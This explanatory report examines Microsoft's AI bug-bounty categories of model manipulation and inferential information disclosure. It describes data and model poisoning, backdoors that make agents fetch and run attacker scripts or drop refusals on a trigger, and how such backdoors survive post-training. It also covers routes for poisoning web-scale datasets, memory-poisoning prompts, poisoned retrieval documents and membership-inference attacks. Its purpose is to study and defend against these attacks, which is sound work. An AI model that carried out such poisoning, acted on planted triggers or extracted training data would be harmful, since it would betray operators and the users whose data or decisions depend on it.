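# Model manipulation and inferential information disclosure as categories in AI bug bounties

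## What is an AI bug bounty, and where did these categories come from?

A bug bounty is a program that pays outside researchers who report security flaws in an organization's products under published rules. An AI bug bounty covers products built on machine-learning models, such as chatbots, so the organization must decide which kinds of model misbehavior count as security flaws. In August 2023 Microsoft named three kinds specific to AI systems, and in October 2023 it began paying for reports of them. This report covers two of the three. Model manipulation is interference with a model during training that changes how the finished model behaves. Inferential information disclosure is the use of a model's responses to work out protected data, such as the records it was trained on. The third kind, inference manipulation, is making a finished model answer a particular request wrongly. Microsoft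 has since revised the list, and it removed model manipulation from its award tables in September 2025.

### From report to payment

A researcher who finds a flaw in a Microsoft product reports it through the portal of the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles such reports. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, whose terms date from November 20, 2026, the report should name the type of issue and the affected product, give step-by-step instructions for reproducing the problem, include proof-of-concept code, and explain what an attacker could do with the flaw. For flaws in its Copilot chatbot, Microsoft has also asked for the conversation's ID, which the researcher gets by typing "/id" into the chat.

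Microsoft says a triage team typically decides within two US business days whether the report concerns a security vulnerability. If it does, the case gets a number and a manager, and engineers take from a few days to two weeks to try to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity. Cases rated Critical or Important go to the product team for a fix. Microsoft closes the rest, rated Moderate or Low, and the portal shows them as "Complete" even though the flaw may not have been fixed.

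Once engineers have reproduced and rated the flaw, a bounty team decides whether it earns an award, which may be paid before the flaw is fixed. Microsoft pays for the first eligible report and treats later ones as duplicates, though it may pay something for a duplicate that adds new information. The size of the award has also depended on the quality of the report. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* sets out three levels of quality, the highest of which requires a reliable proof of concept and a correct analysis of the cause. For reports filed from October 20, 2026, a single standard of completeness replaces these levels. The researcher must keep the finding confidential until the flaw is fixed and withhold detailed exploit code for another 30 days. A researcher who disagrees with the severity rating or the amount can ask for one re-review.

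The severity rating decides whether engineers fix a flaw and whether the finder gets paid. Microsoft takes the rating from a bug bar, a published table that assigns a severity to each type of flaw. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explained why the company stopped relying on individual judgment. Under an older scheme, whoever filed a bug scored it from 1 to 10 on five scales, such as damage potential and ease of exploitation, and averaged the scores. In Sullivan's hypothetical example, a developer and a tester score the same database flaw in a web page for administrators. The developer's average is 3.8 and the tester's is 10. They give the same reason for their damage potential scores, but the developer chooses 5 and the tester chooses 10.

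The bug bar replaces the scores with a lookup table. The person filing the bug picks an effect from a fixed list of six (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege), notes whether the flaw affects a user's machine or a server, and adds a few facts about its reach, such as whether an anonymous attacker could exploit it. The table gives one of four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. In the template Sullivan published, a team could rate a bug higher than the table's level but never lower.

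A lookup of this sort needs fairly distinct types of flaw, but few flaws in AI systems fall into such types. AI vulnerabilities often depend on probabilistic behavior that older threat models did not anticipate. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) connects this with difficulty in classifying, reporting and even repairing the vulnerabilities.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

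Suppose an insurer puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about claims. The assistant runs on a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a piece of text into a likely continuation. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running a great deal of text through the model and adjusting the weights until the model predicts that text well. In this case, the text is public web pages and then several years of the insurer's own correspondence. Using the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, no matter how many customers use the assistant.

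The insurer's software sits between the customer and the model. It assembles the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, such as to discuss only claims and never promise a payment. It then adds the customer's policy record from a database, and finally the customer's message. The same software checks logins, stores past conversations and may let the model operate tools, such as one that sends email. Microsoft's cloud security benchmark similarly separates the protection of models and training data from the protection of the surrounding application, its plugins and its orchestration layer (the code that passes data between the model and everything else).

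The separation matters for bounties because a broken login check on the insurer's site is an ordinary web flaw, whether or not the product uses AI. Microsoft needed new categories for attacks that go through the model.

### The 2019 supplement and the first Bing rewards

Microsoft's engineers had a list of such attacks almost four years before the company put a price on them. In a supplement to the bug bar dated November of that year, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) set out nine threats for staff who triage security issues in machine-learning systems. Data poisoning, the corruption of training data, came first. Model stealing meant re-creating a model by querying it in the ordinary way, and model inversion meant recovering private training data by searching for the inputs that made the model most confident. Membership inference, deciding whether a given record was in the training data,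 was on the list too. The others were:

- adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker subtly alters a query to get the response he wants;
- adversarial examples in the physical world, such as colored light that hides a stop sign from a self-driving car;
- attacks on shared, ready-made models that many developers reuse;
- backdoored algorithms from a malicious supplier;
- "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query turns a system to a task its creator never intended.

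The supplement covered only deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix, and left out accidental failures.

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) set out the severities in a companion guide, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and developers depended on uncurated public datasets. They rated targeted poisoning Critical, and model stealing Important for security-sensitive models and Moderate for the rest. They gave membership inference no severity because they considered it "a privacy issue, not a security issue", and left any response to the privacy staff. By 2023 Microsoft had changed its position on membership inference.

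Both documents were guidance for engineers and offered no awards. They also predate the chatbots that made these questions pressing. Neither has an entry for one user extracting another user's messages. In prompt injection, instructions placed in what a model reads make it act against its operator's or user's intent. The closest entry to this is neural net reprogramming.

When Microsoft first extended a bounty to Bing, in spring 2023, it paid for conventional flaws. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Opens Bing Chat Bug Bounty Program* reported rewards of $500 to $15,000 for flaws in Bing and its new chatbot, Bing Chat. The types it listed included SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another visitor's browser. In the revision history of Microsoft's own *M365 Bounty Program*, the entry for April 27, 2023 adds the domain bing.com but does not mention a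 chatbot. Bing Chat ran on that domain, so a web flaw in the chat page would presumably have qualified. But no row of the program's award table describes an attack on a model's training or an inference drawn from its answers.

### The three categories of August 2023

Microsoft closed that gap, at least on paper, when it posted *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* on August 8, 2023, under the byline anpaverd. The post added three top-level categories to the bug bar.

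**Inference manipulation** covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. Microsoft included two types of flaw in this category. The first, command injection, is the ability to insert instructions that make the model depart from its intended behavior. For example, someone might send the insurer a claim letter with a line in white text telling the assistant to email the policyholder's record to an outside address. The attack counts as command injection if the assistant does so when an employee asks for a summary. Microsoft doesn't count injecting irrelevant information as a vulnerability, but it does count an instruction that sets the model to a completely different task. It chose the term "command injection" to be stricter than "prompt injection" in this respect, but also broader, since a specially made image can carry the command instead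 of text.

The second type, input perturbation, is the ability to alter a valid input so that the model gives a wrong output. It mainly concerns systems that make decisions. If the insurer also used a model to grade photographs of car damage, an example would be a barely visible change to the pixels that reliably turned "scratched" into "written off". A vulnerability requires a clear change to a valid input, a consistent error and a demonstrable effect on security, so a collection of photographs that the model grades wrongly does not qualify on its own.

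For both types, severity depended on who was affected. Microsoft excluded cases in which only the attacker saw the manipulated answer. It rated a flaw higher if other users saw the answer or if the answer was used to make decisions about them. A later edition of the classification no longer contains model manipulation. It uses the name prompt injection and describes harm more precisely. It rates a flaw Critical if an attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything, and Important if the victim has to click something. Harmful or false content goes through a separate process.

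In **model manipulation**, the attacker tampers with the training data, the model's design, or the training code. The report must show that this tampering caused an effect in the finished model. Someone could attempt this by slipping doctored letters into the correspondence that the insurer trains on. The white text in the claim letter works only when the assistant reads that letter, while a poisoned model goes out to every customer and stays poisoned until someone replaces or retrains it.

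**Inferential information disclosure** covers flaws that let an attacker infer information about a model's training data, its architecture or weights, or other people's inputs. Microsoft's types included inferring hidden attributes of a training record or properties of the whole dataset, model stealing, extracting system prompts or other users' inputs, and membership inference, which is now treated as a security matter. A flaw counts only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, but Microsoft did not define "sufficient" numerically. Microsoft rates severity by the sensitivity of the data, on the scale it already used for its online services.

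Inferential information disclosure differs from the older category of information disclosure in how the attacker gets the information. In the later edition, Microsoft states explicitly that the attacker must infer it "using the model itself", for example through its legitimate interface. Reconstructing the insurer's model from its answers is therefore inferential disclosure, while downloading the same weights from a badly configured storage account is plain information disclosure, even though the insurer loses the same thing. Similarly, Microsoft classes direct modification of a trained model's stored weights as tampering, not model manipulation.

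### Public taxonomies and the October bounty

Several public lists already covered much of the same material. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, had just published its top ten risks for applications built on large language models. Microsoft called its categories similar to these but "not always one-to-one". Some of the OWASP risks fell under older rows of the bug bar, and Microsoft meant the new categories for every kind of AI model, not just language models.

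Microsoft's categories match the OWASP list most closely for attacks that change a model's behavior. The 2025 edition of the list, which the generative AI bounty program 0DIN cites in its own classification, includes prompt injection (LLM01) and data and model poisoning (LLM04). These correspond fairly well to Microsoft's prompt injection and model manipulation. Disclosure is harder to match because the name of OWASP's LLM02, sensitive information disclosure, is broad enough to cover a leak by any route, whereas Microsoft's rule would divide such leaks between two categories.

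Microsoft began using the classification as a basis for payment on October 12, 2023, when it opened its AI bounty with Bing as the first product. The bounty covered the chatbot and image generator on bing.com and the Bing features in the Edge browser and two mobile apps, with awards of up to $15,000. In the announcement, Microsoft credited the new classification and an earlier, invitation-only research challenge. Only flaws rated Important or Critical qualified, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. One example it gave was using crafted prompts to make the chatbot reveal confidential information held in its weights.

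The outcomes that Microsoft said it would reward did not fit neatly into the three categories. *Security researchers can pocket financial rewards in the new Microsoft AI Bounty* (BetaNews, 2023) lists several, including changing Bing's chat behavior for all other users, changing that behavior by setting debug flags, and breaking the protections that keep one conversation's memory out of another. Debug flags are part of the software around the model. A change that affects every user could come from a poisoned model or a bad server setting, and only the poisoning would be model manipulation.

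## What counts as model manipulation?

Under the definition Microsoft published in August 2023, interference during training counts as model manipulation only if it has a demonstrable effect on the finished model that would not occur otherwise. Severity depends on whether the finished model affects anyone besides the attacker. This was Microsoft's position in 2023 and 2024, before it removed the category from its award tables.

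### Model poisoning, data poisoning and tampering

The category contained two types of flaw, model poisoning and data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), the training code or the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as how much each batch of examples can change the weights. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data before training.

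*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contains fairly clean examples of both model poisoning and data poisoning. It concerns models that write text by filling in masked words. Its main attack changes the training process itself, which Microsoft would have called model poisoning. A comparison attack leaves the process alone and alters only the data, adding a trigger and a target output to between 0.1% and 2.5% of the training examples. Microsoft would have called this data poisoning.

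A November 2024 copy of Microsoft's classification puts both types in one row, so the distinction didn't affect severity. The types do differ in the access an attacker needs. Anyone who can publish a web page might get text into a training set, while changing the training code usually requires access to the developer's own systems.

Microsoft classes editing the stored weights after training as tampering, so it is neither type. If someone steals an engineer's password at the insurer and uses it to change the training code, that is model poisoning. If he instead uses it to edit the weights file after training, that is tampering, even if customers see the same misbehavior. The insurer can restore an edited file from a backup, but it has to retrain a poisoned model or replace it with one trained before the poisoning.

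The November 2024 copy has only two severity levels. A flaw is Critical if the affected model makes decisions about other users or generates content that they see directly, and Low if only the attacker sees the results. The August 2023 announcement had put attacker-only cases out of scope, but the difference hardly affected payment because the bounty covered only Important and Critical flaws. The table doesn't grade the harm that the planted behavior does, so, read literally, it gives the same Critical rating to a backdoor that makes the insurer's assistant print nonsense and to one that makes it approve fraudulent claims. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

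### How a backdoor gets into a model and stays there

Microsoft's example of poisoning is a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the insurer trains its assistant on past correspondence and uses it to recommend whether to pay small claims. An attacker wants the assistant to recommend payment whenever a claim names a garage he has invented. He gets documents into the correspondence in which the garage's name is always followed by approval of a claim.

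The model predicts these documents better if its weights link the garage's name to approval, so training moves the weights in that direction. No legitimate letter mentions the garage, so the rest of the data doesn't counteract this link. The finished assistant handles ordinary claims as before. It passes the insurer's tests because none of them contains the garage's name, and the attacker then files a claim that includes it.

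Developers usually train a chat assistant in at least two stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training uses much smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor introduced through the web text may survive post-training, because each example changes the weights only to improve the model's response to that example. If no example contains the trigger, none directly corrects the response to it. Post-training can still weaken the backdoor, because all of the model's behavior depends on the same weights and changes made for one purpose affect other behavior. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the backdoor survives.

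### How a control model shows the cause

To check Microsoft's condition that the effect be absent without the poisoning, the developer trains a second model the same way but without the poison, then gives both models prompts that contain the trigger. If only the poisoned model misbehaves, the poison is very likely the cause. The developer also gives the poisoned model the same prompts without the trigger. If it then behaves normally, the misbehavior is a backdoor and not a general fault.

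*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports both comparisons. The researchers trained models to carry out tasks by typing computer commands, and planted a backdoor that made the models download and run a script from an attacker's server. The clean models never issued that command, with or without the trigger. The poisoned models issued it in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from their own test prompts. A clean model would hardly ever type that exact command by chance, so the attribution is about as secure as it can be.

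The poisoned models also scored as well as the clean ones on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the poisoning.

A control matters even more when poisoning only changes how often a model does something. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make models favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their clean models favored the chosen company between 51% and 57% of the time, depending on the model's size and stage of training. If a poisoned model favors it 54% of the time, that doesn't show the poisoning worked without a comparison to a clean model of the same size. This kind of bias has no trigger, but it could still have counted as model manipulation, because Microsoft gave the backdoor only as an example.

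Usually only the developer can train a control for a commercial model, and this limits what an outside researcher can prove.

### How much poison an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attacker must control more text as models grow, which eventually becomes unrealistic.

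*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. The other half, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions, and they trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

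The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a gauge of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

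This is strong evidence against the percentage assumption, but only for a narrow kind of backdoor. The researchers chose gibberish output because they could measure it directly after pretraining. They didn't put the models through the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives it. Microsoft's test applies to the final model, so the 250-document result doesn't meet it.

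In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they did not draw a general rule from only three cases.

A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives post-training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data in three stages, first on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning (trial and error with automatic scoring) on command-line tasks. They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters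 that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a victim might well type in ordinary use. After all three stages, the attack succeeded on the following shares of test prompts.

| Model size | Ordinary text in the user's request | Rare string planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
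| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The measure favors the attacker, because a prompt counts as a success if the model issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was low straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and jumped when the first stage of post-training taught it that format. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

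The figures in the table come from poisoned documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the researchers instead used sample conversations that showed the behavior, the 92.7% figure fell to 3.2%. They suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned habit of responding but leave a learned "fact" uncorrected. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

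These rates came from far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of this training set was roughly 500,000. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses for the largest model and the rare-string trigger. The finished agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the lower rate at the larger dose suggests a good deal of noise. Results also varied at the full dose, where one of the three runs reached 20.0% against an average of 10.5%. A few hundred documents are therefore enough to make a raw model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but neither study shows that they are enough to make a finished assistant do something harmful.

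In the company-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, however, most of the poison's effect did not survive later training. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing up to 0.1% poison, then trained them on clean instructions. Before the clean training, the largest poisoned model favored the attacker's company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for its control. Afterwards, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, so the poison faded more in larger models. Hu and colleagues, in contrast, found that their backdoor got stronger with model size.

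The two results may not conflict. The preference had no trigger, so any ordinary conversation in post-training could correct it. The poison Graf and colleagues used also consisted of questions followed by answers, which is closer to the acted-out conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues than to the statements of fact Hu and colleagues used. But this explanation is a guess, because the groups measured success differently and neither tested the other's target behavior. Frontier models are also far larger than any in these experiments, and Hu and colleagues list scale as an open question.

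### Routes into a deployed assistant

These experiments start with poisoned data already in the training set. A real attacker has to get it there, and could try to do so at several points in the insurer's assistant.

The most open of these is the web text used for pretraining. In its row on poisoning, Microsoft's table cites one work, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). They observed that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and that each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can serve any image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries.

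The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded such lists. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, and answered every request with a "not found" error. To estimate the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained an image model on it. In 60% of cases, the model put a chosen picture in the category the researchers had picked for it.

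Their other method targeted the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without editing anything, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents this way. They added that bans and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker well below that.

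They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset, and found none in the two datasets they checked. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. After they told the maintainers, those of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if an image changes at all. But websites often resize and re-encode pictures, so a strict check also rejects many harmless images. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

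Buying a listed domain or timing an edit requires knowing exactly what a dataset contains. Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't know this and simply posts comments on as many web pages as possible. They estimated his chances on archived pages, without posting anything on live sites:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section that they could detect.
- 71.9% of the comments inserted there survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
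- 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text.

Multiplying these probabilities gives each attempt about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final set, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The estimate uses a single public set of filters, and large AI companies' crawlers and filters may behave differently. Some sites where a comment section was detected may also reject comments from bots.

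The content of the poison also affects how likely it is to reach the model. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies remained. Poison placed in advertisements failed because crawlers usually save pages in a form that leaves out the ad text.

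Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, gives attackers a narrower opening. Those examples might be the insurer's correspondence, much of which strangers wrote. AI companies also often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that how practical this is has been studied less. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

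The GPT-3.5 experiment shows why Microsoft's severity rating depends on who uses the model. Anyone who fine-tunes a private copy of a commercial model can put a backdoor in it. If nobody else used that copy, Microsoft would have rated the flaw Low or out of scope, but it would have rated the same poisoning Critical in a model that served other customers.

User feedback is a third possible entry point. Developers collect human judgments of which answers are better and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during later training. Souly and colleagues cite experiments in which Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor by poisoning these judgments, and a later benchmark in which such attacks proved feasible. Whether a member of the public could do the same through a commercial assistant's thumbs-up button depends on whether the developer trains on those clicks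 and how many other clicks it collects.

Finally, the insurer almost certainly got its model from a supplier rather than pretraining its own, and anything planted in the model came with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for NIST by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), lists model poisoning of generative AI as a supply-chain attack. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) likewise describes supply-chain attacks as a way to pass compromised models on to later users. Safety training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues cite Hubinger and others (2024), who fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived safety training.

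Microsoft's definition fits this route awkwardly. A backdoor that the supplier trained into the model is interference during training, whereas one that a middleman added by editing the weights before passing the file on is tampering. The insurer receives a bad file either way and may be unable to tell which happened. Microsoft also did not specify whether "training" meant only its own training or could include a supplier's.

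### Poisoned memory and poisoned documents

Two other attacks are easy to confuse with model manipulation because their effects also persist. Many assistants now have a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to the model's input in later conversations. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to write to this memory. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and reports that their success varied between assistants and over time.

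If the note does get into memory, the assistant may favor the company for weeks. Nobody has retrained the model, though to the user it looks a lot like one with a planted preference. The note affects only the user whose memory contains it, who can find and delete it in the settings. Microsoft classed the technique as prompt injection and memory poisoning, and reserved "model poisoning" for cases where the model itself is compromised during training.

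The choice of category greatly affects severity. Under the November 2024 classification, a prompt injection that only influences the assistant's output is a content-related issue, not a security flaw. If someone had produced the same biased recommendation by poisoning the training data of a model that other people use, the flaw would have been rated Critical. A researcher could perhaps argue that writing to a victim's memory is a privileged action on the victim's behalf, and therefore a security flaw, but the table doesn't make clear whether it is.

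Poisoned retrieval documents are a more borderline case because they can affect every user. In retrieval, the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The insurer's assistant might look up repair prices this way. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can try to control the answers to particular questions without any training.

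The attack can work with very few documents, though reported success rates differ. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. *TRIS* (2026) reports success rates of 0% with one document per question, 47% with two and 66% with five, in tests on 100 questions. Its proposed filter held the rate to 10% or less.

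A poisoned document can stay in the collection for months and mislead every customer who asks a relevant question, so it would pass Microsoft's test about other users. But it fails the test about training, because it stops affecting answers as soon as the insurer deletes it. If a model has been trained on a poisoned letter, deleting the letter afterward does not change the model.

The same text can move from one category to the other. If the insurer later fine-tunes its model on saved conversations or on the document collection, anything an attacker planted there becomes training data. It would then count as data poisoning if someone could show that the effect appears in the new model but not in a control.

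Press coverage often uses "model manipulation" loosely to mean prompt injection. Microsoft's post on memory poisoning warns of users whose AI "has been manipulated", and Google's bounty rules use "manipulating models" and "context manipulation" with different meanings. Under Microsoft's 2023 scheme, a report of a hidden instruction in a web page that changed an assistant's answers belonged under inference manipulation, regardless of the report's title.

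## What can be inferred about the training data, and how well?

An attacker who can't put anything into the insurer's training data may still be able to find out what is in it. Suppose the correspondence includes a letter that a clinic sent to support an injury claim. It gives the patient's name, date of birth and postcode, and mentions that she has epilepsy. Microsoft distinguishes four types of inference about training data, and an attacker would learn something different about this letter from each.

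### The four types and their severities

In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular record, or group of records, was in the training data. For example, an attacker who already has a clinic's letter about a patient, or has guessed its wording, learns only that an insurer trained its model on it. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of the record, such as the patient's name and date of birth, and uses the model's answers to work out the rest, such as her diagnosis. In training data reconstruction, the attacker recovers a sufficiently accurate copy of the letter itself. Property inference concerns the dataset as a whole. For example, the attacker might learn what share of injury claimants have epilepsy without learning who they are.

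In a June 2026 copy of its classification, Microsoft rates the four types by the sensitivity of the training data.

| Type | Highly confidential or confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |

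Microsoft classes customer data and payment data as highly confidential, and business account data as confidential. General data is business data not meant for the public, such as a postcode that isn't linked to anyone. Public data is meant for everyone, such as open-source code. The clinic's letter would presumably count as customer data. Even so, no entry in the table is rated Critical, and membership inference is always rated below Important, the level an award normally requires, however sensitive the records are.

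This ranking agrees with the usual view among researchers. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage, and attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks. But the harm from membership inference depends on the dataset. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the dataset reveals the diagnosis. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of epilepsy patients, an attacker who confirmed that the letter was among them would learn the same thing as from attribute inference, but Microsoft's table would rate the flaw one level lower.

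Attribute inference has its own difficulty because a model can guess correctly about someone whose record it never trained on. If the attacker mentions that the patient takes a drug prescribed mainly for epilepsy, almost any language model will suggest epilepsy. In its examples of reconstruction and property inference, Microsoft describes results that "would not have been possible without access to the model". Its entry for attribute inference lacks this wording, which wouldn't exclude the epilepsy guess anyway because the attacker did use the model. A better test is whether the model does better on the patient's record than on the records of similar patients outside the training data.

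In property inference, the attacker tries to distinguish a model trained on more of the sensitive records from one trained on fewer. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoning the training data made this test more effective, so an attacker can use model manipulation for inferential disclosure. However, most recent measurements on language models concern membership inference and the extraction of training text.

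### Membership inference as a test on the loss

Membership inference usually starts from the model's loss on a record, a number that measures how badly the model predicts it. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all n tokens. A token the model expected adds almost nothing to the sum, and a surprising one adds a lot. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence that a text was among them.

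The simplest attack flags every record whose loss falls below a fixed threshold as training data. It makes mistakes because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard acknowledgment letter will have a low loss whether or not the insurer trained on it, while a letter full of unusual names and drug doses may have a fairly high loss even if the insurer did train on it.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each record against its own standard. The attacker trains many models himself on similar data, some with the record and some without it. These are called shadow models or reference models. He notes each one's loss on the record and fits a bell curve to each of the two groups. He then takes the loss of the model he is attacking and computes the likelihood ratio

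Λ = p(observed loss | record in the training data) / p(observed loss | record not in the training data).

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker flags the record as a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test finds more members at the same false-alarm rate. This holds exactly only if the attacker knows the true distributions, and his bell curves only approximate them. The attack is called LiRA, for likelihood ratio attack.

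Suppose shadow models trained on the clinic's letter have an average loss of 2.0 on it and those not trained on it have an average of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the insurer's model has a loss of 2.1, the likelihood ratio is about 20, which is fairly strong evidence that the insurer trained on the letter. For the acknowledgment letter, the two averages might be 0.9 and 1.0, with the same standard deviation. A loss of 0.9 would then give a ratio of only about 1.1, even though the loss is much lower.

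### Error rates and base rates

Carlini and colleagues ran the simple threshold attack on an image classifier to show why the usual measure of success is misleading. Half of the candidate images were members, and the attack classified 60% of them correctly. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were members. None of the 1% with the highest loss were members. The attack was therefore good at showing that an image was not in the training data, but useless for showing that it was.

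"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks that try to determine whether a user's data was in the training set. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone.

For this reason, they recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple threshold attack found no members. LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

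False positives matter so much because members are usually rare among the records an attacker would check. Suppose the attacker has 100,000 candidate letters and the insurer trained on 1,000 of them.

| | Attack with 10% true positives and 0.1% false positives | Attack with 60% true positives and 40% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, out of 1,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 99,000 | 99 | 39,600 |
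| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 1.5% |

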